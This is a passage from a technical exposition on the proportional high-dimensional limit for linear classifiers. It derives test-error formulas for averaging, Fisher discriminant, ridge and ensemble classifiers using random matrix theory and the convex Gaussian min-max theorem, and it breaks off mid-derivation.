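# Predicting the test error and robustness of linear classifiers when dimension grows with sample size

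## The proportional limit and the distribution of a test score

A linear classifier assigns an input to one of two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features. Logistic regression, Fisher's linear discriminant and the linear support vector machine all produce such a rule, but they choose the weights differently. For an input x with p features and a vector w of p weights, the weighted sum w′x is called the score, or logit, and its sign is the predicted label. The true label y is +1 or −1.

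The p weights are estimated from n labelled examples. Textbook statistics mostly treats the case where n is far larger than p, so the data determine every weight accurately. Many applications fall well outside this case. A document classifier, for example, may have one feature for every word in the dictionary and far fewer documents than words. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, start from the observation that linear methods that use all the features at once often work well in such problems. With so few examples per feature, the data determine no single weight accurately, but the classifier's overall error rate can still be very predictable. When n and p are both large and of similar size, exact formulas give this error rate for a range of training methods, and they depend mainly on the ratio p/n.

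### Training, testing and two models of the data

The training error is the fraction of the n examples that the classifier gets wrong. The test error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, one from the same source that played no part in the choice of w. Many training methods choose w by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They take a loss function ℓ, which is large when the score and the label disagree, and minimise its average over the training set, usually with a penalty on large weights. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, the quantity to minimise over w is

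(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ w′xᵢ) + (λ/2) |w|²

The loss ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) gives logistic regression, and ℓ(t) = (1 − t)²/2 gives least squares on the labels. Mai and Liao (2025) point out in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* that the penalty also makes the solution unique when p exceeds n. Without it, many weight vectors could fit the data equally well.

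Computing a test error requires an assumption about how the data are generated. Nearly all the exact results assume one of two models of the data.

In the Gaussian mixture model, the label y is drawn at random from ±1, and the features then follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and a covariance matrix Σ that both classes share. The best possible weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Because the two classes overlap, even these weights give an error probability of Φ(−√(μ′Σ⁻¹μ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The running example has equally likely labels, identity covariance and |μ| = 1.5, so the best possible error is Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%.

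In the teacher-student model, the features x are drawn first, from a normal distribution with mean zero. The label y then depends on a hidden weight vector w\*, called the teacher. In the noiseless version, y is the sign of w\*′x. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) allows noisy versions, in which w\*′x only sets the probability that y = +1, for instance through a logistic curve. The trained classifier is called the student. With a noiseless teacher, the lowest possible error is zero, because the student can match the teacher exactly.

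Bayes' rule applied to the balanced mixture gives log-odds of 2μ′Σ⁻¹x in favour of y = +1, so the labels given x follow a logistic teacher with w\* = 2Σ⁻¹μ. The two models differ in their features, which form two clouds in the mixture and one in the teacher-student model.

Both models need a rule for how signal strength changes as p grows. Mai and Liao keep |μ| and the eigenvalues of Σ at order one, so that the classes neither merge nor become perfectly separable. In the running example with p = 500, a typical input lies about √500 ≈ 22 away from its own class mean, while the two class means are only 3 apart. The classes are therefore not compact clusters with a gap between them. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, warn against low-dimensional intuition because a high-dimensional random vector is almost never near its mean, and two independent draws of centred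 noise are nearly at right angles to each other. Nearly all of the distance of 22 lies in directions unrelated to the label. Projecting an input onto μ keeps the whole signal and only noise of standard deviation 1, which makes an error of 6.7% possible. Training has to find that direction in 500 dimensions from limited data.

### Which limit?

In a real data set, n and p are fixed. We let them grow to get a good approximation, and there is more than one way to do this.

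Suppose n = 1,000 and p = 500. Classical asymptotic theory keeps p at 500 while n grows without bound, and in that limit any sensible method finds the right direction and reaches the best possible error. The proportional limit instead lets n and p both go to infinity while p/n tends to a fixed positive number, here 1/2. (Physics papers usually quote the inverse ratio, n/p.) In the running example, the error of the simplest training method then tends to 8.7%, compared with the best possible 6.7%. Both results are mathematically correct, but the proportional limit is the one that describes a data set with 1,000 samples and 500 features.

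The failure of the classical approximation is easiest to see in the sample covariance matrix. Suppose the p features are independent with mean zero and variance one, so every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1. Each off-diagonal entry of the matrix estimated from n samples differs from its true value by about 1/√n. There are p² entries, so their squared errors add up to about p²/n. This total equals the sum of the squared distances of the estimate's p eigenvalues from 1, so the average squared distance is about p/n. That average goes to zero as n grows with p fixed, but if p/n stays at 0.5, a typical eigenvalue remains about 0.7 away from 1 however large n becomes.

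Balakrishnan (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, gives the limiting edges of the spectrum when p is below n as (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². At p/n = 0.5, the eigenvalues spread from about 0.09 to 2.91. Even with ten samples per feature, they spread from 0.47 to 1.73.

This matters because Fisher's discriminant multiplies by the inverse of the estimated covariance. At p/n = 0.5, the inverse magnifies some directions about 34 times as much as others, although the true variance is the same in every direction. Once p exceeds n, some eigenvalues of the estimate are zero, so it has no inverse.

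Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory and Rademacher complexity give bounds on the test error without taking any limit, and these bounds hold for every n, p and labelling rule. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels, and the bound adds a term of that size to the training error. If p is at least n, a linear classifier can reproduce any labels on n generic inputs, since this means solving n equations in p unknowns. A bound for the family of all linear classifiers is then vacuous. Yet at p = n in the running example, simply averaging the training data gives a classifier that errs 10.6% of the time.

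Bounds that account for the size of the weights do better, but they still don't predict how well lightly penalised classifiers can perform. Dobriban and Wager simulated a discriminant classifier with a ridge penalty at n = p = 500, using features whose correlation decays with the distance between them. Classical heuristics correctly predict that the classifier fails without a penalty. With a penalty, a Rademacher analysis suggests an excess error of order √(p/n)/λ, which is informative only when the penalty is heavy. In the simulations, a light penalty did well when neighbouring features were strongly correlated. No Rademacher bound predicts this, but their limiting formula closely matched the simulated error.

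*Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) compares Rademacher bounds, the pessimistic case, with the error of a student learning from a matching teacher, the optimistic case. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) compares standard bounds with exact results for convex ERM and finds the bounds limited even in this simple setting. The bounds remain valid, but they also cover labelling rules much harder than a hidden linear score, so they have to be loose on easy problems. Balakrishnan compares choosing between exact formulas and bounds to choosing between a central limit theorem and a tail bound. The exact formulas are sharp because they assume a data model, and their predictions are only as good as that assumption.

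### From p weights to two numbers

Take the mixture model, and suppose training has finished, so that w is now just some vector. Draw a fresh example. Its features equal yμ plus normal noise with covariance Σ, so its score equals y·μ′w plus a weighted sum of the noise. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal. Given the label, then, the score is normal with mean y·m and variance q, where

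m = μ′w and q = w′Σw

The classifier errs when y times the score is negative. In both classes that product is normal with mean m and variance q, so

test error = Φ(−m/√q)

The formula holds for any finite n and p and any training method, but it requires the input to be independent of w. It fails on the training examples because w depends on them, so their scores follow a different distribution.

Doubling w doubles both m and √q, so the error depends only on the direction of w. With identity covariance, m/√q equals |μ| cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and μ. The error in the running example is then Φ(−1.5 cos θ), and training affects it only through θ. Dobriban and Wager find that the same holds for a general covariance Σ, provided one measures angles in the geometry that Σ defines. The cosine is then the ratio of the classifier's margin m/√q to the best possible margin. If the classes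 have unequal probabilities π₊ and π₋, or the classifier adds an intercept b to the score, the error is π₊Φ(−(m + b)/√q) + π₋Φ(−(m − b)/√q).

In the noiseless teacher-student model the reduction is a piece of plane geometry, which *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents for the perceptron, the physicists' name for a linear classifier. Let the covariance be the identity. Only two quantities decide whether the student errs, the teacher's score w\*′x and the student's score w′x, and both depend only on the projection of x onto the plane that contains w\* and w. A round normal cloud has no preferred direction, so the projection is equally likely to point anywhere around the circle. In that plane the teacher's decision boundary is a line through the origin, the student's boundary is another, and the two lines cross at the angle θ between the weight vectors. Teacher and student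 disagree in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ, out of a full turn of 2π. Hence

test error = θ/π, with cos θ = w′w\* / (|w| |w\*|)

A student at right angles to the teacher does no better than chance, and one that is 18 degrees off errs 10% of the time. Noise changes the form of the error only slightly. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) treats a teacher whose inputs carry extra noise of variance σ², and the error becomes arccos(cos θ/√(1 + σ²))/π. The noise weakens the correlation between the two scores, exactly as a larger angle would. With σ = 0.5, even a student that recovers w\* exactly disagrees with 14.8% of the labels.

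Vilucchio and colleagues again use two scalars, the overlap between w and w\* and the squared length of w. Given the length of the teacher, these determine the joint normal distribution of the two scores. With k classes, the scalars become k × k matrices. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) derives a limiting error that still depends on the trained weights only through those matrices.

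This is progress because m and q converge to constants in the proportional limit for a wide range of training methods, so predicting the test error amounts to finding those constants. The vector w, by contrast, has p random entries, and a new training set would change all of them. Liao and Mahoney stress that many scalar functions of large random vectors and matrices stay close to their means, even though the vectors and matrices themselves do not, and m and q are functions of this kind. For classifiers that invert a covariance matrix, the constants can be found using a deterministic equivalent, a non-random matrix that can replace the random one inside such scalars.

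The same reduction applies to performance measures other than the error rate. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) treats the test score as the central object because many such measures are functions of its distribution. The paper also makes clear that the reduction depends heavily on this distribution being normal. Normal features guarantee that it is, but other features require a central limit theorem, which can fail when the weights align with a direction in which the data are not normal.

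### The averaging classifier

One training method is simple enough to work out in a few lines. Multiply each training input by its label and take the mean:

w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The averaging classifier is less artificial than it seems, because ERM with a heavy enough ridge penalty nearly reduces to it for any smooth loss with ℓ′(0) < 0. Setting the gradient of the ridge problem to zero gives λw = −(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(yᵢw′xᵢ) yᵢxᵢ. A very large λ forces w towards zero, and all the training scores with it. Then ℓ′ takes nearly the same value on every example, so w is nearly a positive multiple of the average above.

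In the running example, each yᵢxᵢ is normal with mean μ and identity covariance, so their average is μ + z/√n, where z is a vector of p independent standard normal variables.

The mean is m = |μ|² + μ′z/√n. The second term has standard deviation 1.5/√n and disappears, so m tends to |μ|² = 2.25.

The variance is q = |μ|² + 2μ′z/√n + |z|²/n. The middle term disappears in the same way. The last one does not, because |z|² is a sum of p squares that average one, so |z|²/n tends to p/n. Each weight is off by only about 1/√n, but there are p weights, and their errors pile up in q. That single term is the whole cost of dimension:

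test error → Φ(−|μ|² / √(|μ|² + p/n))

When p stays fixed as n grows, p/n goes to zero and the formula gives the best possible error. The formula gives an error of 8.7% at p/n = 0.5, 10.6% at p/n = 1, and 18.4% at p/n = 4.

Classical theory can also supply a correction term. Dobriban and Wager cite Efron's 1975 analysis of the angle for fixed p, in which cos θ tends to 1 and n(1 − cos θ) converges to a scaled chi-squared distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom. For the averaging classifier this gives cos θ ≈ 1 − p/(2n|μ|²), which is also the first-order expansion of the proportional formula for small p/n. The last column of the table uses this approximation.

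| p/n | Angle between w and μ | Test error, proportional limit | Test error, fixed p with first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.9° | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 25.2° | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 33.7° | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 53.1° | 18.4% | 43.4% |

The correction is sufficient at ten samples per feature, but it is noticeably off at one. At four features per sample it is useless, predicting near-chance accuracy for a classifier that is right more than 80% of the time. According to the proportional formula, the averaging classifier needs about 4.2 samples per feature to come within one percentage point of the best possible error, whether there are a hundred features or a million.

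The test error approaches its limit quickly as n and p grow. At n = 1,000 and p = 500, the fluctuations of m and q make the test error vary from one training set to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, so any one training set of that size will give a test error close to 8.7%.

Balakrishnan states an equivalent formula, in terms of the distance 2|μ| between the means, for a classifier that also estimates the midpoint between the classes. The two formulas agree if the aspect ratio in Balakrishnan's is taken to be the number of features divided by the number of samples in each class, which is 2p/n when the classes are balanced. Estimating the midpoint does not increase the test error in the limit.

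The p/n term comes from noise in the training sample, and it appears in the derivation above even though μ is held fixed throughout. Dobriban and Wager note that Saranadasa's 1993 formulas for closely related classifiers lack this term. They attribute the difference to their treating the class means as random where Saranadasa held them fixed, but that cannot be the full explanation for this case.

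### Origins of the regime

The averaging formula is nearly sixty years old. Dobriban and Wager report two attributions, one to unpublished work by Kolmogorov in 1967 and one to a paper that Raudys published in Russian the same year. Deev in 1970 and Raudys in 1972 then obtained the limiting error of Fisher's discriminant, and Serdobolskii treated penalised versions in 1983. Raudys and Young wrote their review, *Results in statistical discriminant analysis* (2004), because most of the Soviet results were still unknown to researchers in the West. The two names do appear in some later work, such as *Moments and Root-Mean-Square Error of the Bayesian MMSE Estimator of Classification Error* (2013), which assumes "Raudys-Kolmogorov asymptotic conditions". Around 1990, physicists reached the same limit by treating the weights of a perceptron like the interacting parts of a disordered magnet, and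 they made the teacher-student model their standard problem. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) takes its teacher perceptron from Gardner's work of 1989 and traces its line of research through Seung and colleagues in 1992 and Watkin and colleagues in 1993 to the statisticians. By 1993 statisticians, including Saranadasa, had also begun to study discriminant rules in this regime. Yaakoubi and colleagues date the start of the random-matrix analysis of ERM to work that El Karoui and colleagues published in 2013. The field now has three main toolkits, parts of which predate that work: random matrix theory, approximate message passing (an iterative algorithm whose progress a few scalars describe exactly) and the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces a training problem that contains a large Gaussian matrix with one that contains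 two Gaussian vectors. Yaakoubi and colleagues observe that all three lead to essentially the same system of equations for Gaussian data.

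## Random-matrix formulas for discriminant and ridge classifiers

The averaging classifier takes no account of how the features vary together. Fisher's linear discriminant does, through an estimated covariance matrix. Let μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ be the averaging classifier's weights, which double as an estimate of μ, and let

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢμ̂)(xᵢ − yᵢμ̂)′

be the sample covariance within the classes. Fisher's discriminant uses the weights w = S⁻¹μ̂. Regularised discriminant analysis adds a ridge penalty and uses w = (S + λI)⁻¹μ̂.

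Ridge regression on the labels gives a weight vector w with the same direction as the discriminant's for the same λ. Setting the gradient of the ridge problem to zero gives (S + μ̂μ̂′ + λI)w = μ̂, and the extra term μ̂μ̂′ changes only the length of w. A formula for the discriminant's test error therefore also applies to the least-squares classifier.

All these weights have an explicit formula, so the mean m = μ′w and the variance q = w′Σw of the test score are explicit functions of the training data. Both are hard to analyze because they contain the inverse of a large random matrix.

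### The resolvent and the Marchenko–Pastur equation

The matrix Q = (S + λI)⁻¹ is the resolvent of S. (The general definition is (S − zI)⁻¹ for a complex number z, and ridge classifiers need only z = −λ.) The average of its diagonal entries,

s(λ) = (1/p) tr Q,

equals the average of 1/(eigenvalue + λ) over the eigenvalues of S. As a function of λ, it is the Stieltjes transform of the eigenvalue distribution, evaluated at −λ. Liao and Mahoney point out that the trace discards the eigenvectors, while the resolvent keeps them. Classification needs them, because m and q depend on how μ lies relative to the eigenvectors of S.

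A short calculation gives the limit of s when the true covariance is the identity. Write g for p/n and uᵢ for the noise in example i. Estimating μ does not affect the limit, so treat S as (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢ′. By definition SQ + λQ = I. Taking traces and dividing by p gives

(1/p) Σᵢ (1/n) uᵢ′Quᵢ + λs = 1

The terms in the sum are awkward because Q depends on uᵢ. Let Q₋ᵢ be the resolvent computed without example i, and let d = (1/n) uᵢ′Q₋ᵢuᵢ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a rank-one change, gives (1/n) uᵢ′Quᵢ = d/(1 + d). Now uᵢ and Q₋ᵢ are independent, so d is close to (1/n) tr Q₋ᵢ. Leaving out one example of n barely changes the trace, which makes d close to gs. Substituting this into all n terms leaves

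s/(1 + gs) + λs = 1

This is the Marchenko–Pastur equation for identity covariance. It is a quadratic in s with one positive solution. The corresponding eigenvalue distribution is the Marchenko–Pastur law, with edges at (1 ± √g)², as in the previous section. For p below n and no penalty, the solution is s = 1/(1 − g). The average inverse eigenvalue is therefore 2 at p/n = 0.5 and 10 at p/n = 0.9, although every eigenvalue of the true inverse covariance is 1.

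For a general covariance Σ, the same leave-one-out step yields a whole matrix,

Q̃ = (Σ/(1 + δ) + λI)⁻¹, where δ = (1/n) tr(ΣQ̃)

The second equation determines the single unknown δ. Q̃ is a deterministic equivalent of Q, which means that replacing Q with Q̃ in normalised traces such as (1/n) tr(AQ) and in forms a′Qb gives the right value in the limit, provided that A, a and b are bounded and do not depend on the data. With identity covariance, Q̃ is s times the identity.

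### Fisher's discriminant with fewer features than samples

In the running example μ̂ is again μ + z/√n, with z standard normal. For normal data, S is independent of μ̂. The mean of the test score is

m = μ′S⁻¹μ + μ′S⁻¹z/√n

The second term vanishes in the limit. In the first term, we can replace S⁻¹ with its equivalent I/(1 − g), so m tends to |μ|²/(1 − g).

The variance is q = μ̂′S⁻²μ̂. The correct factor for the effect of S⁻² is the average of the squared inverse eigenvalues, which is larger than the square of their average. Using the equivalent twice gives the smaller value, 1/(1 − g)², because it ignores the dependence between the errors of the two factors, which are the same random matrix. The correct factor needs a separate two-resolvent calculation, most easily done by taking a derivative. Since dQ/dλ = −Q², the average of the diagonal of Q² is −s′(λ). Differentiating the Marchenko–Pastur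 equation and setting λ = 0 gives 1/(1 − g)³. At p/n = 0.5 this factor is 8, while using the equivalent twice gives 4.

The signal in μ̂ contributes |μ|² times this factor and the noise contributes g times it, so

q → (|μ|² + g)/(1 − g)³

and therefore

test error → Φ(−|μ|² √(1 − g) / √(|μ|² + g))

This is the averaging classifier's formula with an additional factor of √(1 − g) in the margin. In Dobriban and Wager's interpretation, estimating the class means multiplies the best possible margin by |μ|/√(|μ|² + g), and estimating the covariance reduces it by a further factor of √(1 − g).

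In the running example, Fisher's discriminant has a test error of 16.9% at p/n = 0.5, compared with 8.7% for averaging. Its error rises to 34.4% at p/n = 0.9. Both classifiers use the same μ̂, so the difference comes entirely from Fisher's discriminant inverting a noisy estimate of a covariance that needed no correction.

The comparison favors averaging because it assumes identity covariance, where ignoring the covariance is correct. Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix can change averaging's predictions but not the discriminant's, so the discriminant's formula holds for every Σ once μ′Σ⁻¹μ replaces |μ|². Dobriban and Wager fix the signal strength |μ| and compare the two methods' worst cases over all covariances whose eigenvalues average 1 and lie between two bounds. The discriminant does worst when the covariance is the identity, and averaging does worst when every eigenvalue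 equals one of the two bounds. With |μ| = 1.5, p/n = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.1, the discriminant has the better worst case only when the upper bound exceeds about 7.1.

### The error peak at p = n

As p approaches n, the factor √(1 − g) goes to zero and the test error goes to 50%. The lower edge of the spectrum also reaches zero at p = n, so the inverse magnifies the noise in μ̂ without limit in some directions.

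When p exceeds n, S has no inverse, but the ridge classifier still has a limit as λ shrinks to zero, namely the smallest weight vector that fits every ±1 label exactly. Its margin is |μ|² √(1 − n/p) / √(|μ|² + p/n). The factor √(1 − n/p) grows again as p increases past n.

| p/n | Averaging | Least squares, no penalty | Least squares, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 16.9% | 13.9% |
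| 0.9 | 10.2% | 34.4% | 19.0% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 50% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 18.4% | 21.8% | 21.5% |

More data can therefore make the unpenalised classifier worse. With 500 features, increasing the training set from 250 to 450 examples raises its error from 22% to 35%.

The peak also occurs in least-squares regression. For identity covariance and noise variance σ², Liao and Mahoney give the limiting prediction error, excluding the noise itself, as σ²/(n/p − 1) when p is below n. When p is above n, it is σ²/(p/n − 1) plus (1 − n/p) times the squared length of the true weights. Both expressions diverge as p approaches n. The error therefore rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. In their simulations with 512 features, a penalty of 0.00001 left a high peak, and a penalty of 0.1 removed most of it. The table shows the same effect for classification,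 where λ = 0.1 lowers the error at p = n from 50% to 19.7%. The penalty works because it keeps every eigenvalue of S + λI at or above λ.

### Adding a ridge penalty

Dobriban and Wager derived the limiting error of regularised discriminant analysis for a general covariance. They make a random-effects assumption: the coordinates of μ are independent random variables with mean zero and variance α²/p, so that |μ|² is close to α². Let t run over the eigenvalues of Σ, and define three averages over them:

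- A, the average of 1/(t + κ)
- B, the average of t/(t + κ)²
- C, the average of t²/(t + κ)²

The number κ solves λ = κ(1 − g × the average of t/(t + κ)). In an equivalent form, their result is then

test error → Φ(−α²A √(1 − gC) / √(α²B + gC))

κ acts as an effective penalty. Up to a scale factor, Q̃ is (Σ + κI)⁻¹, so inverting the noisy S with penalty λ resembles inverting the true Σ with the larger penalty κ. The factor √(1 − gC) comes from the two-resolvent calculation. With no penalty and p below n, κ is 0 and C is 1, so the factor reduces to √(1 − g). When p exceeds n, κ stays positive even as λ goes to zero, because having too few samples itself acts as a penalty. This explains why the error falls beyond the peak.

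Dobriban and Wager show that the best penalty λ for ridge regression with noise variance 1 is (p/n)/α², which is proportional to p/n and shrinks as the signal grows. If the true weights are normal, ridge regression with this penalty is also the Bayes estimator.

In classification the penalty only stabilizes an inverse, and its best value has no comparable formula. In the running example the best penalty is infinite at every p/n, because averaging works best there. It is finite for a less convenient covariance, such as one where half of the features have variance 1 and half have variance 0.1. With μ drawn as above and scaled so that the best possible error is still 6.7%, the formula gives the following:

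| p/n | Averaging | No penalty | Best λ | Error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.8% | 8.2% | 0.024 | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 27.7% | 16.9% | 0.046 | 14.3% |
| 1 | 31.6% | 50% | 0.054 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 33.8% | 0.15 | 32.9% |

The best penalty grows with p/n, but not proportionally. The penalty matters very little at ten samples per feature but a great deal near p = n.

As the signal grows stronger, the best regression penalty goes to zero, while the best discriminant penalty tends to a positive constant. Dobriban and Wager find that the best discriminant penalty increases with the signal when neighbouring features have correlation 0.9 and the correlation decays with distance.

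A one-number summary of the covariance is also not enough to predict the test error. Dobriban and Wager compared a covariance whose eigenvalues follow an exponential distribution with one that describes populations on a branching family tree. The two have similar condition numbers (the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue), and the best possible error was held at 1% in both simulations. Regularised discriminant analysis did far worse on the exponential covariance, and the formula matched the simulated errors. Ridge regression performed about equally well on both.

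### What random effects leave out

The random-effects assumption spreads μ evenly over the eigenvectors of Σ. The quadratic form μ′Qμ then becomes α² times a trace, and the result depends on Σ only through its spectrum. In real data, however, the difference between class means may well align more closely with some eigenvectors than with others.

Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis*, drop the assumption. Their formula uses the distribution of the eigenvalues of Σ and the distribution of the squared length of Σ^(−1/2)μ across the eigenvectors. The approximation holds at finite n and p with an error of roughly 1/√n, as long as p/n stays away from 1.

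The ridge classifier's error can depend heavily on how μ aligns with the high- and low-variance features. In the two-variance example, with p/n = 0.5 and a fixed penalty of λ = 0.5, the formula gives an error of 8.9% if μ lies entirely among the high-variance features and 21.7% if it lies entirely among the low-variance ones. In both cases, the best possible error is 6.7% and the unpenalised discriminant has an error of 16.9%. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights most in low-variance directions, so it helps when the signal lies elsewhere and hurts when the signal lies in those directions.

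Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations with 100 features, 100 samples per class and a best possible error of 10%. The classifier did worst when the mean difference lay along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Stretching the data along that eigenvector to increase the variance twentyfold improved the classifier's performance. In practice, one has to estimate which directions to stretch, and their proposed classifier does so only for a few directions whose eigenvalues stand apart from the rest.

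### Averaging several least-squares classifiers

Cherkaoui, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Bootstrap Ensemble Classifiers*, extend the method to ensembles. They split the training set into K subsets, train a ridge-penalised least-squares classifier on each, and average the K scores. (The title says "bootstrap", but the subsets are disjoint, so there is no resampling.)

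The variance of the averaged score includes terms that pair a classifier with itself, which need the two-resolvent calculation because the same resolvent appears twice. In the terms that pair classifiers from different subsets, the resolvents are independent, so each can be replaced by its deterministic equivalent.

Splitting the data into K subsets also moves the error peak, because each classifier is trained on only n/K examples. In the running example with p/n = 0.1 and no penalty, a single classifier has an error of 8.2% and an average of five has 9.3%. With ten subsets, each subset has as many samples as features, and the error rises to 50%. With forty, it falls to 7.3%, close to the averaging classifier's 7.1%.

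In Cherkaoui and colleagues' simulation, with 100 features and a penalty of 0.0002, the error peaked near ten subsets in both theory and experiment. This fits a total of 1,000 training examples, which would give each subset as many examples as features. The paper describes 1,000 examples per class, so presumably half were for testing. With larger penalties and identity covariance, the error fell as the number of subsets grew. With correlated features, every split raised the error, so a single classifier did best. This makes sense if splitting acts like a heavier penalty, since many small subsets push the ensemble towards plain averaging.

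*Asymptotic Analysis of an Ensemble of Randomly Projected Linear Discriminants* (Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues, 2020) studies an average of Fisher discriminants, each trained on a random low-dimensional projection of the features. In the limit, the ensemble is equivalent to a ridge discriminant whose penalty λ depends on the projection dimension. It cannot outperform a ridge discriminant with a well-chosen λ, although it may require less computation.

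### Which steps need Gaussian data

Most of the random-matrix argument does not require Gaussian noise. The leave-one-out derivation requires noise of the form Σ^(1/2)z, where z has independent entries with tails light enough to keep uᵢ′Q₋ᵢuᵢ near its mean. The Marchenko–Pastur theorem requires only independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and variance one, and a spectrum of Σ that converges. Liao and Mahoney's deterministic equivalent assumes a bounded largest eigenvalue and sub-Gaussian entries, whose tails decay at least as fast as a normal distribution's. Dobriban and Wager's ridge regression theorem requires only a bounded twelfth moment.

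Their discriminant theorem has stricter assumptions. It requires normal features within each class, eigenvalues of Σ between two positive constants, and slightly more than four moments for the coordinates of μ. In the proof, normality makes S independent of μ̂. It also makes the test score normal, so m and q determine the error. Dobriban and Wager expect that a Lindeberg argument, which replaces Gaussian entries with non-Gaussian ones a few at a time, could extend the result to other distributions with matching moments.

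Cherkaoui and colleagues assume that every Lipschitz function of the data (one with a bounded rate of change) stays close to its mean, with fluctuations that do not grow with the dimension. The features need not be normal or independent. Smooth transformations of Gaussian noise satisfy this condition, including images from a generative network. The condition is enough to control m and q. Their theorem also concludes that the test score is normal, but the condition alone does not guarantee this. For example, if one feature is uniformly distributed and μ points along it, the data satisfy the condition, but the score's distribution retains part of the uniform shape.

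They report one clear failure of the theory, on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features. The theory predicts that error rises when the data is split into 17 subsets, close to where each subset has as many samples as features, but the measured error stays flat. They attribute this to categorical features, which is odd because the 30 features in the standard version of this dataset are all numerical measurements of cell nuclei.

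## Fixed-point equations for logistic regression and other convex losses

Least squares is unusual in having an explicit formula for its weights. Logistic regression and the support vector machine define w only as the minimiser of a training loss, so there is no inverse matrix to replace with a deterministic equivalent. Their test error still depends only on the mean m and variance q of the test score, and in the proportional limit m and q solve a small system of equations. This system is derived from the relation between the score an example gets after training on it and the score it would have had if it had been left out of training.

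### The proximal operator and the Moreau envelope

Call y·w′x, the argument of the loss ℓ, the signed score of an example. For a number δ > 0, the proximal operator of ℓ is

prox_δ(r) = the value of a that minimises ℓ(a) + (a − r)²/(2δ)

The minimum value, as a function of r, is the Moreau envelope M_δ(r). The proximal operator moves a score from r to a point a with lower loss, subject to a penalty that grows with the squared distance. A larger δ weakens this penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a + δℓ′(a) = r.

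For squared loss, (1 − t)²/2, the solution is (r + δ)/(1 + δ), so every score moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − t), which support vector machines use, leaves scores above 1 unchanged and raises lower scores by δ, up to a maximum of 1. Logistic loss has no closed form, but the equation is easy to solve numerically. With δ = 1, a score of −1 moves to −0.40 and a score of 3 moves only to 3.05.

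The Moreau envelope is a smoothed version of the loss that never exceeds it. Its derivative at r is ℓ′(prox_δ(r)), which exists even when ℓ has a corner.

### From a Gaussian matrix to two Gaussian vectors

The convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT) is one way to find m and q. In the running example, yᵢxᵢ = μ + zᵢ with zᵢ standard normal. Let Z be the n × p matrix with rows zᵢ′, and let uᵢ = μ′w + zᵢ′w be the signed training scores.

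**Write training as a min-max problem.** Treat u as a free variable and enforce its definition with a vector v of n multipliers. Training then minimises over w and u, and maximises over v, the expression

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(uᵢ) + (1/n) v′(m·1 + Zw − u) + (λ/2)|w|²

where m = μ′w and 1 is a vector of ones. The random matrix now appears only in the term v′Zw.

**Replace the matrix.** The theorem permits the substitution

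v′Zw → |v| ζ′w + |w| ε′v

where ζ has p independent standard normal entries and ε has n. Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications*, give the exact statement. The variables must range over compact convex sets, and the rest of the expression must be convex in the minimised variables and concave in the maximised ones. Then the probability that the original optimum misses a constant c by more than a given amount is at most twice the same probability for the simpler problem. If the simpler optimum settles on a constant, so does the training loss.

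The substitution works because the two expressions have nearly the same covariances. Adding an independent standard normal variable multiplied by |v||w| to v′Zw gives it the same variance as the substitute at every (w, v). Between two pairs (w, v) and (w̃, ṽ), the covariances then differ by (|w||w̃| − w′w̃)(|v||ṽ| − v′ṽ), which is nonnegative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Gordon's 1985 inequality converts this ordering of covariances into an ordering of min-max values. Removing the added variable introduces the factor of two. Convexity allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped, which gives the bound in the other direction.

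**Reduce to scalars.** Fix m and q = |w|². The part of w at right angles to μ has length √(q − m²/|μ|²), and its best direction is opposite to ζ. This makes ζ′w approximately −√p times that length. Let rᵢ = m + √q εᵢ. The maximum over v is finite only if

(1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − rᵢ)² ≤ (p/n)(q − m²/|μ|²)

Each rᵢ has the distribution of a fresh example's signed score. Training can therefore move the scores away from what fresh data would give, but only within a budget proportional to p/n. Minimising the loss within that budget gives uᵢ = prox_δ(rᵢ), where 1/(2δ) is the budget's Lagrange multiplier. The sum over examples then converges to an expectation over a standard normal ε. What remains is to minimise over m and q, and maximise over δ,

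E M_δ(m + √q ε) − (p/n)(q − m²/|μ|²)/(2δ) + λq/2

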